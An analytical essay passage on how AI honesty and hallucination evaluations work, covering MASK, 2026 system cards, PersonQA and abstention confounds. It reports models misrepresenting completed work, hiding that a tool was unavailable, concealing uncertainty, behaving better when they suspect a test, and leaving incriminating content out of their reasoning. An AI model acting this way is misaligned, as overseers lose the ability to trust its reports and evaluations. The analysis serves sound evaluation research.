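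Suppose a fix for false claims about people has taught a model to say "I don't know" whenever a user asks about Elling. MASK would record that the model has no belief about her, so nothing it said under pressure could count as a lie. The same problem would arise with the censored Chinese models, because a model that gives the official falsehood in answer to a neutral question would appear to believe it. MASK is therefore better for checking whether a fix has affected honesty about other subjects than for checking whether the model really doesn't know about Elling. To check that, the researchers would need fill-in-the-blank sentences or a probe of the model's activations.

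The researchers define belief as consistency across related questions, and acknowledge that people dispute whether language models believe anything. They reply mainly that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, which suggests the checks measure something real. But as with edited models, consistency can't distinguish a belief from a well-rehearsed answer.

A defender of the models might also say that drafting a misleading press statement for a client is different from lying to the client. The researchers excluded obvious fiction, but they assumed an intent to mislead from the design of each example instead of testing for it. When they later asked GPT-4o, outside the role, whether it had lied, its answers agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time. This suggests that the model could identify which statements were false, but not that it had meant to deceive anyone.

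### What developers published in 2026

Developers describe their tests in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. The 2026 cards contain some relevant figures, but they rarely list errors about people separately from other errors.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes one hallucination test, which uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The test measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did substantially better than Sol on the first measure and significantly better on the second.

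These measures resemble two levels of reach, since one concerns a known false claim and the other errors in general. But the test favours new models on known false claims, because its designers chose conversations in which an older model had made a particular mistake. A new model with the same overall error rate would probably make different mistakes, so a fall in repeated errors is weaker evidence of improvement than a fall in all errors. The two cards' hallucination sections also don't break the results down by abstention, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from answering less.

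OpenAI's tests of whether a model is honest about its own work are more informative, because better knowledge of the world alone can't explain an improvement on them. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra in coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports. It also failed ten times as often to admit that a search tool was unavailable. However, OpenAI changed much of Astra's training at once, and Astra's card does not attribute the improvement to better factual accuracy.

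For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also replayed past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write the final reply. Compared with a similar replay of GPT-5.5, it estimated that concealed uncertainty had fallen by 10% and false claims of completed work by about 30%. It did not correct for the number of comparisons, and it found that replayed rates typically differed from real ones by a factor of about 1.5. Comparing one replay with another removes some of this error, but a 10% change is still small. OpenAI also relied on the model's written reasoning to judge such behaviour. This may work less well for Astra, which OpenAI found less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

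Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the Astra card does not always properly explain its tests. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark was one of their examples.

An Anthropic system card from early 2026 has a chapter on honesty, with separate tests of factual questions, facts in several languages and false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model rejected 80.0% of false premises, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

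On a set of multilingual questions, Mythos Preview gave wrong answers 12.1% of the time and said it was unsure 55.2% of the time. If the rest of its answers were correct, it was right about 73% of the time when it answered. The summary calls this well calibrated, but the figures alone don't support that, because a model could abstain on more than half the questions and still choose badly which ones to answer.

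The card also compares five models on MASK, but a high score would be hard to interpret as honesty because the benchmark's public examples have been available since 2025 and the original scoring counts an evasive answer as a success.

Models may also behave better because they suspect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. In the nine-copy experiment, a fix could appear to improve honesty only because it made the model quicker to recognise a test, so the researchers should record how often each copy mentions being tested.

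Independent tests also have limits, because users may not be able to tell from a single score how often a model answers wrongly and how often it withholds an answer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, the best result so far, on an index of knowledge and hallucination that runs from −100 to +100. If the index subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, as its range suggests, that score could mean 77% correct and 23% wrong, or 54% correct and 46% withheld.

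### PersonQA and the missing comparison

OpenAI used to publish results from PersonQA, a test specifically about people. Willison's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* quotes the company's description of it as a set of questions that aims to elicit hallucinations. In a table of developers' own figures, Anand (2025) lists 47% accuracy and a 16% hallucination rate for the o1 model in December 2024. If both are shares of all the questions, o1 gave no definite answer to about 37% of them.

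The scores got worse in the spring of 2025. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reports hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* reports OpenAI's explanation that o3 made more claims overall, and so more correct ones as well as more false ones. So o3 may have answered more readily than o1 without having less knowledge about people, which is the abstention problem in reverse. The explanation fits o4-mini less well, because a smaller model probably does have less knowledge.

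The hallucination sections of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards report only the test on flagged conversations, not PersonQA. OpenAI may still use PersonQA internally, but outsiders can no longer tell from those sections whether its models are making fewer false claims about people, even though complaints about such claims drew regulators' attention to the company.

Even a complete set of PersonQA scores would not settle whether training away false claims about people makes models more honest in general. OpenAI's o1 and o3 differ in training data, methods and much else, so a difference between their scores can't isolate the effect of one fix. OpenAI also warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones first released. If OpenAI had quietly corrected claims about some people between those versions, the baseline would already include the correction.

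No published experiment compares the same model before and after a fix for false claims about people. The closest example is a change of style. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, a model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart. Answers to health questions became about 12% shorter on average, and the score on OpenAI's main health test fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100.

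The update shows that a developer can compare two versions released three weeks apart and publish an unflattering result. OpenAI could do the same when it next changes a model in response to complaints about false claims. It already has PersonQA for other people, SimpleQA for other subjects and a way to replay real conversations, and MASK is public. It would only have to run these tests on both the version from the day before the fix and the version from the day after.
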